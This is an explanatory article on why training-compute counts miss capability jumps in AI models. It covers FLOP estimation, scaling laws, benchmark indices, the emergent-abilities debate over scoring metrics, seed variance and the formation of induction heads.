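# Capability jumps that compute-based measures of AI systems miss

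## How AI systems are trained and how their compute is counted

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is the standard measure of an AI system's size, and researchers plot progress against it and some laws use it to set thresholds. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest training runs take more than 10^25 FLOP. Models improve fairly steadily with more compute as long as developers keep the same training method, but compute becomes a less reliable measure when the method changes.

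### From raw text to assistant

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters to improve these probabilities.

Most companies don't publish the details of their training runs, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Anyone can therefore follow the training of the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, from start to finish.

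Training began with pretraining on about 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, with a large collection of academic papers mixed in. At every position in the text, the model produced probabilities for the next token, and the training software slightly adjusted the parameters to make the actual next token more likely. This requires no human labeling because the correct token is already in the text. Two shorter stages followed with the same objective. The first, midtraining, used text richer in mathematics, code and question-answering. It consisted of two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, which the team then merged. The second used 100 billion tokens chosen to accustom the model to long documents.

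The result is the base model, which continues text but isn't necessarily helpful. When given a question, it may answer it or write more questions in the same style, because web pages contain both questions followed by answers and lists of questions.

Post-training covers all training after this point. For the Think version of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, Ettinger and colleagues used three methods in turn. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on example answers of the desired kind. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers and shifts the model towards the better one in each pair. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers to problems in areas such as mathematics or programming, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The team also trained the same base model into an Instruct version,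 which replies directly and briefly.

Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Pretraining and its two follow-up stages took about 47 of those days. Post-training took about nine, including time spent repeating stages with different settings. The team later ran the RL stage for longer and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

The line between base model and post-training is not sharp. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an analysis of the energy that went into these same models, counts the first round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples as part of the shared base, while Ettinger and colleagues count it as post-training. So two developers who each report on their "base model" may be including different stages of training.

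Running a trained model uses inference compute. Every token it writes takes operations, so a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering uses roughly a hundred times as much compute as one that answers in 100. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), letting models reason at length before answering has brought particularly large gains on hard problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Bengio, Clare and colleagues count this among "post-training" techniques, but it is better to treat it separately, because post-training changes the parameters once, while longer reasoning uses extra compute on every question.

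### Counting the operations

A simple rule gives the training compute of a language model to a good approximation. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter about once, in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per parameter. Learning from that token costs about four more. The software has to work out how the error depends on the parameters, and also how it depends on the intermediate values passed from layer to layer, and each of these calculations is about as large as the original prediction. That makes six:

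C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text comes to

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the input. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, N must count only the parameters in use.

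Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran and the operations each performed per second. Olmo 3 reports enough detail to compare the two methods. For its main pretraining run, the rule gives 6 × 32 billion parameters × 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. The team reported about 9.5 days on 512 chips and a further 35 days on 1,024, which is some 3.5 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the FLOP by the chip-seconds gives 300 trillion operations per second per chip, around 30% of the H100's nominal peak, which is plausible for a run whose reported time includes crashes and restarts. Someone with only the hardware records would have had to guess that 30%, and most of the error in such estimates comes from this guess.

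Post-training compute is harder to count. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* divides RL into two workloads, generating answers and updating the model on them. Generating answers takes about two operations per parameter per token and updating takes about six, so calculating the total requires knowing how much text the model generated during training, which developers seldom publish. It is also unclear whether the count should include the compute used to prepare post-training data. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate and filter this data for its whole model family, while the main pretraining run of the 32-billion-parameter model took about one million. The chips were of different kinds, so the hours do not convert neatly into operations, but including data preparation clearly matters to the count.

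### How loss falls as compute grows

Pretraining loss directly measures how well pretraining has worked. Researchers calculate it on text that the model did not see in training, by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten), and one that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, notes that the two carry the same information and gives the company's own figures for the log-perplexity of 13 base models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes the test text as a fixed set drawn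 from OpenAI's own codebase. Losses need to be measured on the same text to be comparable, because code, poetry and legal contracts are not equally predictable.

Loss falls with compute along a remarkably regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, A × C^(−a), shrinks as compute increases. A sets how large that part is, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks.

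In an invented example, E is 1.70, A is 126 and a is 0.1. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible part | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.00 | 2.70 | |
| 10^22 | 0.79 | 2.49 | 0.21 |
| 10^23 | 0.63 | 2.33 | 0.16 |
| 10^24 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 0.13 |
| 10^25 | 0.40 | 2.10 | 0.10 |

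Each step removes the same fraction of the remaining loss, about a fifth, so the absolute reduction gets smaller each time. The last step in the table uses a thousand times as many operations as the first but lowers the loss by only half as much.

These figures don't show how much a fall of 0.10 in loss changes what a model can do. The model in the top row has a perplexity of about 15, which is equivalent to choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. The model in the bottom row has a perplexity of about eight, but that doesn't establish whether it can write a working program.

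The curve also holds only for one training recipe. Better data or a better design changes A, a or both, so the same compute gives a lower loss. Researchers often express such an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have had to grow to reach the same loss without it, and multiply the raw compute by that factor to get "effective compute".

### Compute, loss and capability

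People who talk about "scale" often conflate compute, pretraining loss and capability. Compute is an input to the training run. Pretraining loss is an intermediate result that describes the base model. Capability is what the finished system can do for a user, after post-training and with whatever inference compute it gets.

Two teams can use the same compute and reach different pretraining losses because one had better data, and systems with the same loss can differ in capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, although RL is where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. (Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes Claude.) Loss can forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends, but it does not reflect later changes to the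 model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, uses OpenAI's published data to compare GPT-4o with the later reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 was far more capable, and much of the gain came from RL.

Pachocki would not deny this, but sees the many techniques in use today as mostly harnessing intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, loss tracks that intelligence, which matters most, and post-training determines how much of it reaches users. Whether this view is right is partly an empirical question, and testing it requires a measure of capability that does not depend on compute or loss.

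### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The obvious candidates are benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. Each benchmark is informative only for a while, because weak models all score near zero, strong models all score near 100%, and models improve too quickly to spend long in between.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by borrowing from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different papers. They give every model a capability K, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score of the model on the benchmark is then

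score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(K − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the public version of the index, compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. Because the same ten-point gain in capability changes the two scores by such different amounts, a single benchmark is a poor basis for judging the size of a jump.

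A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the recorded scores. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark. If models A and B have scores on an easy test, and B and C have scores on a hard one, then B connects A with C. The table of scores can therefore have many gaps. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four in five cells were empty.

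The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. The size of a unit is arbitrary too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fixes both for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 140 is meaningful only relative to other scores, but a ten-point difference should mean the same anywhere on the scale. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not compute or release dates, so plotting the index against compute tests how the two relate without circularity.

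The index's weak point is its assumption that one number is enough to describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say outright that this is false and adopt it for simplicity. The assumption still holds up tolerably well. On benchmarks with more than 25 recorded scores, the fitted values account for 71% of the variation on average. But the errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involves images, presumably because Anthropic cares more about code. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score while being very good in its own field, and that developers who tune for benchmarks can inflate their models' scores. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party page of notes on the group, Anthropic runs an internal version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and its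 scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

### Why people compare systems by compute

The main advantage of compute over direct but imperfect measures of capability is that it is available earlier. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before the training run starts, so the developer knows the FLOP count to within a small margin before there is a model to test. The developer can also predict the loss of a large run using a scaling law fitted to small ones.

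Compute also leaves records, such as chip-hours and logs, that an auditor can check later. European Union guidelines accept either of the two methods above, tracking hardware use or calculating from the model's architecture, provided the result is accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. An operation is also the same unit at every company, whereas a benchmark score depends on the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts allowed. Legislators can therefore write a figure like 10^25 FLOP into law, as the EU did in the AI Act. Above that level, the Act "presumes" that a model matches the most advanced ones, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

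Compute is a convenient measure, but two systems with the same count may not be equally capable. The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 Instruct and its later Olmo 3.1 Think have the same number of parameters and were pretrained on similar amounts of text, so the six-operations rule gives them similar compute counts. Someone who knew only those counts would have expected similar scores when Ettinger and colleagues tested both models on problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. The older model solved almost none of the problems, and the newer one solved most. Between the two models, the team had changed the training data and greatly expanded the post-training. The newer model also writes out long reasoning before it answers.

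## Why steady progress can look like a sudden jump

Scores can jump even when the training method stays the same and only the compute grows. On some tests, every model up to a certain size does no better than guessing, and then a larger one does well. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of these cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do, and say nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

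The best-known case is arithmetic. When asked to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family got almost nothing right across several orders of magnitude of training compute. Accuracy then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, in a model with 13 billion parameters. For three-digit addition alone, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

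A second case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design and suggested trying a different one, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and more compute, about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Four meanings of "jump"

People use "jump" for at least four different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

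In the strict mathematical sense, a jump means that capability rises from one value to a clearly higher one at some amount of compute, without passing through the values in between. Results from a handful of models can't establish this, because a steep enough continuous curve would pass through the same points.

More often people mean a steep but continuous rise, such as addition going from 8% to 80% while the parameter count grows 13-fold.

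A jump can also mean a gain that nobody predicted, which depends on the forecasters as well as the curve. A sudden change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature, and a gradual improvement can surprise people who expected none. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also treats suddenness and unpredictability as separate parts of what Wei and colleagues claimed.

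Finally, a jump may appear because no models of intermediate size were tested. PaLM beat chance on Word in Context at 540 billion parameters but not at 62 billion, and Google had no model between those sizes, so the curve could have any shape in that interval. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang that filled in many such gaps, with 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. But pooling thousands of models could hide one if each model family jumped at a different size.

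A jump is a problem for people who compare systems by compute when the gain in capability is much larger than the earlier relation between the two would predict. The gain could be a true break in the trend or a steep, continuous rise that began just beyond the largest model tested.

### The scoring argument

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many sudden jumps in capability come from how researchers score models' answers.

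They start from the premise that models improve smoothly at predicting each token of an answer. Suppose the loss on those tokens falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss = (N / c)^(−a)

Here c and a are positive constants. Because loss is a negative logarithm, the probability the model gives to the right token is

p = e^(−loss)

It creeps towards 1 as N grows, without a kink anywhere.

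The next premise is that many benchmarks give a mark only for a completely correct answer. If the answer has L tokens, and an error on one token makes an error on the next no more or less likely, the model gets all of them right with probability

accuracy = p^L = e^(−L × (N / c)^(−a))

For an answer of 50 tokens, the results are:

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
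|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of wrong tokens but barely changes the score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 60 points. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the model couldn't do the task at all and then suddenly could.

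Small tests make steady progress look even more like a sudden jump. A model with a true accuracy of 0.5% will score zero on about 60% of 100-question tests.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer may be a single token, and p^L is then just p. Here the jump comes from a threshold: on a question with two options, the score goes from zero to one when the probability a model gives the right option rises from 0.45 to 0.55. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains more generally that a threshold applied to a smoothly changing quantity can produce an apparent jump. The score on the whole benchmark jumps if the probability of the right answer crosses the threshold at about the same model size for most of the questions.

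### Scoring the same answers again

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They scored the same answers by exact match and by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. Exact-match scores on the longer answers showed the familiar flat line and steep climb, while edit distance showed the models improving steadily with size. The team also generated more test problems and found that even the small models got slightly more right than they would by chance.

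Most of the other models with claimed emergent abilities were private, so the team looked at the scoring rules behind the claims. BIG-Bench, a collaborative collection of more than 200 tasks, uses 39 preferred metrics, and at most five of them showed signs of emergence. Exact matching and multiple-choice grading accounted for over 92% of the cases of emergence that Wei had labelled by hand. This evidence is weaker if most BIG-Bench tasks use one of those two rules anyway.

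The team regraded Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public, using the Brier score instead of multiple-choice grading, and the jumps disappeared. On a two-way question, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right option. The team could also create jumps by choosing a different measure. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs make steadily smaller errors as they grow, but they seem to gain an ability suddenly if one counts only the images rebuilt to within a chosen error.

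Berti and colleagues object that counting edits can make a badly wrong answer look nearly right. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is one edit away but off by 7,000. They also object that one of the plots in which the jump seems to vanish has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. They consider the test for emergence on BIG-Bench too strict. The test divides the full range of scores by a typical step between neighbouring models, and a result had to exceed 100 to count as emergent. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5.

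The objection about 2724 is a valid criticism of edit distance as a measure of arithmetic, but Schaeffer and colleagues only needed to show that something underlying exact-match accuracy improves smoothly, and they did so for these tasks. The objection about the axis matters more, because the accuracy curve is just as steep as before and the new plots only explain why.

### How well the premises hold

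Smooth improvement can be fast or slow, and the argument does not establish which. Raising accuracy per token from 0.90 to 0.99 means cutting the loss about tenfold, from 0.105 to 0.010. With an exponent of 0.1, as in the hypothetical scaling law above, this would take more than ten billion times as much compute, which is too gradual to call a jump.

The addition scores imply that the loss on sums falls much faster with model size than the loss on ordinary text usually does. Under the formula, −ln(accuracy) equals L times the loss, so it should shrink as a power of model size. For the three GPT-3 models it is 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22, which gives an exponent of about 0.8 between the first two and 0.9 between the last two. One smooth curve therefore fits the three scores fairly well, but the scaling law for text gives no reason to expect the curve to be so steep.

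Wei and colleagues measured the loss on six emergent tasks. On all six, it improved while accuracy was still near chance, which supports the premise that loss improves smoothly. But on the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply.

The independence premise is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested it on repetitive tasks such as reversing lists, multiplying numbers and moving the disks of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They gave three reasoning models about 200,000 prompts and found that p^L fits the results poorly. In their alternative, small errors in the model's attention (the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use) build up together as the task gets longer, and the answer goes wrong once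 the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which the model can plausibly err. For q = 2 it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is now the length of the task. If both formulas give 50% at length 50, they compare as follows:

| Length | Independent errors (p^L) | Accumulating errors (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 71% | 94% |
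| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 25% | 16% |
| 200 | 6% | 4% |
| 400 | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Accuracy stays high for longer, drops faster, and then tails off slowly. The formula fitted nearly every combination of task and model. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, but it worked again once the prompt prescribed a method. Raju and Netrapalli varied task length, not model size, so they tested the scoring argument only indirectly. Still, a steadily falling noise rate would also raise accuracy from near zero to near one, so the general idea holds even though the percentages from p^L are only rough.

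Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to p^L for another reason. They argue that perhaps 5% to 10% of tokens account for most of the risk of error, because they depend on distant context. If the number of such tokens grows more slowly than the answer's length, long answers are correct more often than p^L predicts. They based this account on other people's results and haven't fitted it to data.

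Some tasks don't allow for partial credit. One of the emergent tasks is to unscramble the letters of a word, and Wei and colleagues considered exact matching the only sensible score because a nearly right word is still the wrong word. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on other tasks, some jumps remain even under continuous scores. Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group (2026), in slides on the scoring argument, doubts that many of the capabilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probability. For example, a mathematical proof may depend on finding one idea, and getting 95% of the tokens right without it is worth little.

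A smooth score is better for studying how a model improves, but the steep curve may be the one that matters to users, who generally need the whole task done. CSET points out that coming close to completing a task is worth little more to a user than failing it entirely.

### Small gains per step and much longer tasks

The same arithmetic can make progress look slower than it is. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, fix the success rate and ask how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never repairs a mistake, then H steps succeed with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives

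H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy per step, the task can be 138 steps long, and at 99.9%, nearly 700. When accuracy is close to 100%, the number of steps is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of the task. A test of single steps would show the move from 99% to 99.5% as a gain of half a percentage point, which a reader might take as a sign that progress was slowing. Task length can keep doubling, as it has in tests of software work, while the gains in accuracy per step get smaller.

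Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then sent it one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. A one-step test would not have shown this difference.

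The models also did worse than the formula predicts. Even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% within 15 turns, whereas a constant 99% per turn would have taken 69. To find the cause, the team inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make new ones, and this happened with larger models too. Models trained with RL to reason before answering did not have this problem. So here too errors are not independent, and p can change during a task.

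In another test, the team gave the models all the words at once and measured the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If steps were independent, these lengths would correspond to 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step. A fivefold difference in task length would then come from a difference of about 0.04 percentage points per step, which is far too small for most benchmarks to detect. The task is artificial, and in real work a model can often notice and undo a mistake, so the exact ratio won't apply there. But the result is a good reason to take a steep rise in task length seriously even when accuracy per step is improving slowly.

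### Explaining a jump and predicting one

According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that Schaeffer and colleagues had "debunked" the work on emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues made a narrower claim, that a sharp rise in a score can reflect smooth underlying improvement. They wrote that nothing in their paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring answers by exact match could disguise gradual improvement.

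Addition is the most favourable case for testing whether anyone could have predicted the jumps. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had known only the scores of the two smaller GPT-3 models, 1% and 8%. Extending a straight line on the usual logarithmic plot would have given about 32% for the largest model. Extending the power law behind p^L would have given about 72%, with a range of 60% to 83% allowing for rounding in the two small scores. The actual result was 80%. The power law would therefore have given a much better forecast, but nobody published it as an explanation of these curves until 2023. It also suits addition unusually well, because each digit is either right or wrong.

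Word in Context gave researchers no trend to extend, because scores stayed at chance. The probabilities behind the scores might not have helped either. On three other multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues tracked the probabilities that LaMDA models gave to right and wrong options. The two moved together as the models grew and separated only at the size where accuracy climbed. The loss improved before that point, but the team could not tell from it when accuracy would start to climb. Two years later, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) still started from the premise that researchers could predict pretraining loss well and specific capabilities much less well.

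Researchers found the smooth scores for arithmetic after the jumps, when they already knew which tasks to look at and what a correct answer looked like. CSET contrasts this with a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks, and experts scored the results. To forecast when a future model would make a real difference to such plans, someone would first have to find a quantity that improves steadily in today's models and show that it leads to that outcome. The number of correct digits is such a quantity for a four-digit sum, but nobody has an obvious equivalent for a months-long project with many ways to fail.

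## Jumps that remain when the scoring is changed

On some tasks, sudden jumps remain even when researchers replace all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, so scoring doesn't fully explain them. Researchers have looked for other causes in the pretraining loss, random variation between training runs and the network's internal mechanisms, and several teams have tried to predict jumps before they happen.

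### Tasks that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, ran twelve tests on each copy, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss.

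On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from US history to law, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. The same happened at about the same loss on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, and on the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

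Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. When the team plotted the scores against compute, models of different sizes followed different curves on most of the tests. So these abilities appeared at a predictable loss but not at a predictable amount of compute.

Scores climb gradually after the change at 2.2, so it is a bend in the curve rather than a leap. But as with Word in Context, scores are flat before the change, so forecasters have no trend to extend.

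To find out whether the scoring had produced the bend, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option showed the same bend. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before the threshold, but a model can improve it that much without learning anything about the questions. In the version they used, which adds up the squared errors on all four options, a model that always answers A with full confidence scores 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Only scores below 0.75 count as progress, and the models didn't reach them until their loss fell below the threshold.

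This is also their reply to the regrading of Google's LaMDA models, where switching to the Brier score had made the jumps disappear. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model scored better on those tasks than it would have by splitting probability evenly among the answers, so the smaller models' smooth improvement may have been better hedging. The calculation depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues normalised the scores.

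The team didn't try continuous scores on GSM8K, so exact matching may still explain the bend there. The 2.2 figure isn't a general constant either, because loss depends on the text and on how the software splits it into tokens. The broader pattern has some independent support. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small models of several sizes learned an artificial recall task at about the same loss, although larger models did so after fewer training examples.

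### The same model trained two hundred times

Most scaling curves have only one model at each size, because training is expensive. But two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different models. The seed is a number that determines the parameters' random starting values and the order of the training data.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on long addition, using 200 random seeds at each model size. The training problems had up to 35 digits, and the test problems had 40. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that mostly couldn't.

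Clusters like these can turn a gradual change into a sharp curve. Suppose that a failed run scores 5% and a successful one 90%, and that the share of successful runs grows steadily with model size:

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| Small | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 73% | 90% |

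The average score rises by 17 points at each step, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 90% in a single step. Someone who trained one model at each size would see one clean jump about 54% of the time, though not always between the same two sizes. About 39% of the time, the score would fall at some point as the models grew.

The addition models behaved much like this. Their most common accuracy jumped at a particular size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. The one real break came at three layers, when highly successful runs suddenly appeared. So there was a minimum size, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

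Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the model's loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, and the runs still fell into two clusters, so exact-match scoring didn't create them.

The team wanted a more realistic test, but training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much. They instead took a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and retrained it from 80 seeds on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mix, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every run was around chance or better. With a model three times larger, every run was already around chance or better at 10%. The loss on MMLU answers also formed clusters, whereas the loss on the training text as a whole formed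 a single smooth peak.

A score near zero on a four-option test is worse than guessing, so those runs had not learned to answer with one of the options. This experiment therefore largely measures whether models have learned the format. The MMLU threshold at a loss of 2.2 might also reflect learning the format, if the models knew some of the answers earlier but couldn't yet match them to a letter. But the same models' scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start, which counts against this explanation. Du and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tests to difficulty.

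An experiment on grammar avoids the problem of format. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules equally well. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary. From "The dog that can't swim will bark", the correct rule gives "Will the dog that can't swim bark?" and the wrong one gives "Can't the dog that swim will bark?" Three-layer models scored around 70% on such sentences, and their scores did not fall into separate groups. Almost every six-layer model settled on one rule. Most learned the correct rule and scored 100%, while a few learned the wrong one and scored 0%.

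Nobody has trained a frontier model 200 times, so it is unclear how much luck matters at that scale. In these experiments the larger models failed less often, which suggests that luck matters most near the size at which models can first learn an ability.

### How one ability forms inside a network

The best-understood internal change is the formation of induction heads, which let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If an unusual name such as "Marlow Quint" appears early in a document, a model with induction heads will predict "Quint" the next time it reads "Marlow".

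This takes two kinds of attention head. Heads are separate attention mechanisms, and each layer of a language model has several. A previous-token head marks every position with the token just before it, so the position of "Quint" carries the mark "Marlow". When "Marlow" appears again, a copying head in a later layer finds the position with that mark and copies the token there. Neither head can do this alone, which helps explain why the ability appears suddenly.

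Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, observed this in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size trained from different random seeds, and asked the models to continue a repeated list of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do so. Some of the smaller models never did, and the rest learned at widely different times. In a typical run, the probability of the right number was close to zero in one saved copy and high in the next, less than 1% of training later.

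The team then checked that the attention patterns were the cause. They took the patterns of 16 heads from the copy that could do the task and imposed them on the copy just before it, which couldn't. That alone recovered most of the difference between the two. The earlier copy could already do the rest of the task and lacked only the right attention patterns.

A sudden change of this kind can leave the total loss almost unchanged. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and the model's probability for those tokens jumps from 1% to 90%. The loss on them falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.0045. Induction heads may cause a visible dip in the loss because copying is useful in so much ordinary text, but narrower skills wouldn't. A smooth loss curve could therefore consist of thousands of small jumps at different times.

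Baherwani and colleagues used an artificial task with few enough parts that they could see each jump separately. Each of 16 outputs depended on three of 16 inputs, and the model had to learn which three. The loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped sharply, each time because the model had learned one more output. When the team biased the attention heads towards the right inputs, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

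A related phenomenon is grokking, or delayed generalisation. A small network memorises its training examples but stays at chance on new ones, then starts getting the new ones right, sometimes long after it has fitted the training data. Du and colleagues suggest a link to language models, which usually have far too much text to memorise but may fit one pattern in it, such as addition, long before the rest.

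Knowing the mechanism makes the timing predictable, at least in small models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), 30 models with identical settings acquired induction at different times. When the previous-token head formed predicted their order almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically with 15% of training still to go before induction appeared. But this warning sign works only if the head has no other use. In an artificial language where knowing the previous token was helpful in itself, the head formed even in the ten runs where the experimenters had blocked the ability, giving a false alarm each time. A stricter rule that included more of the mechanism gave no false alarms.

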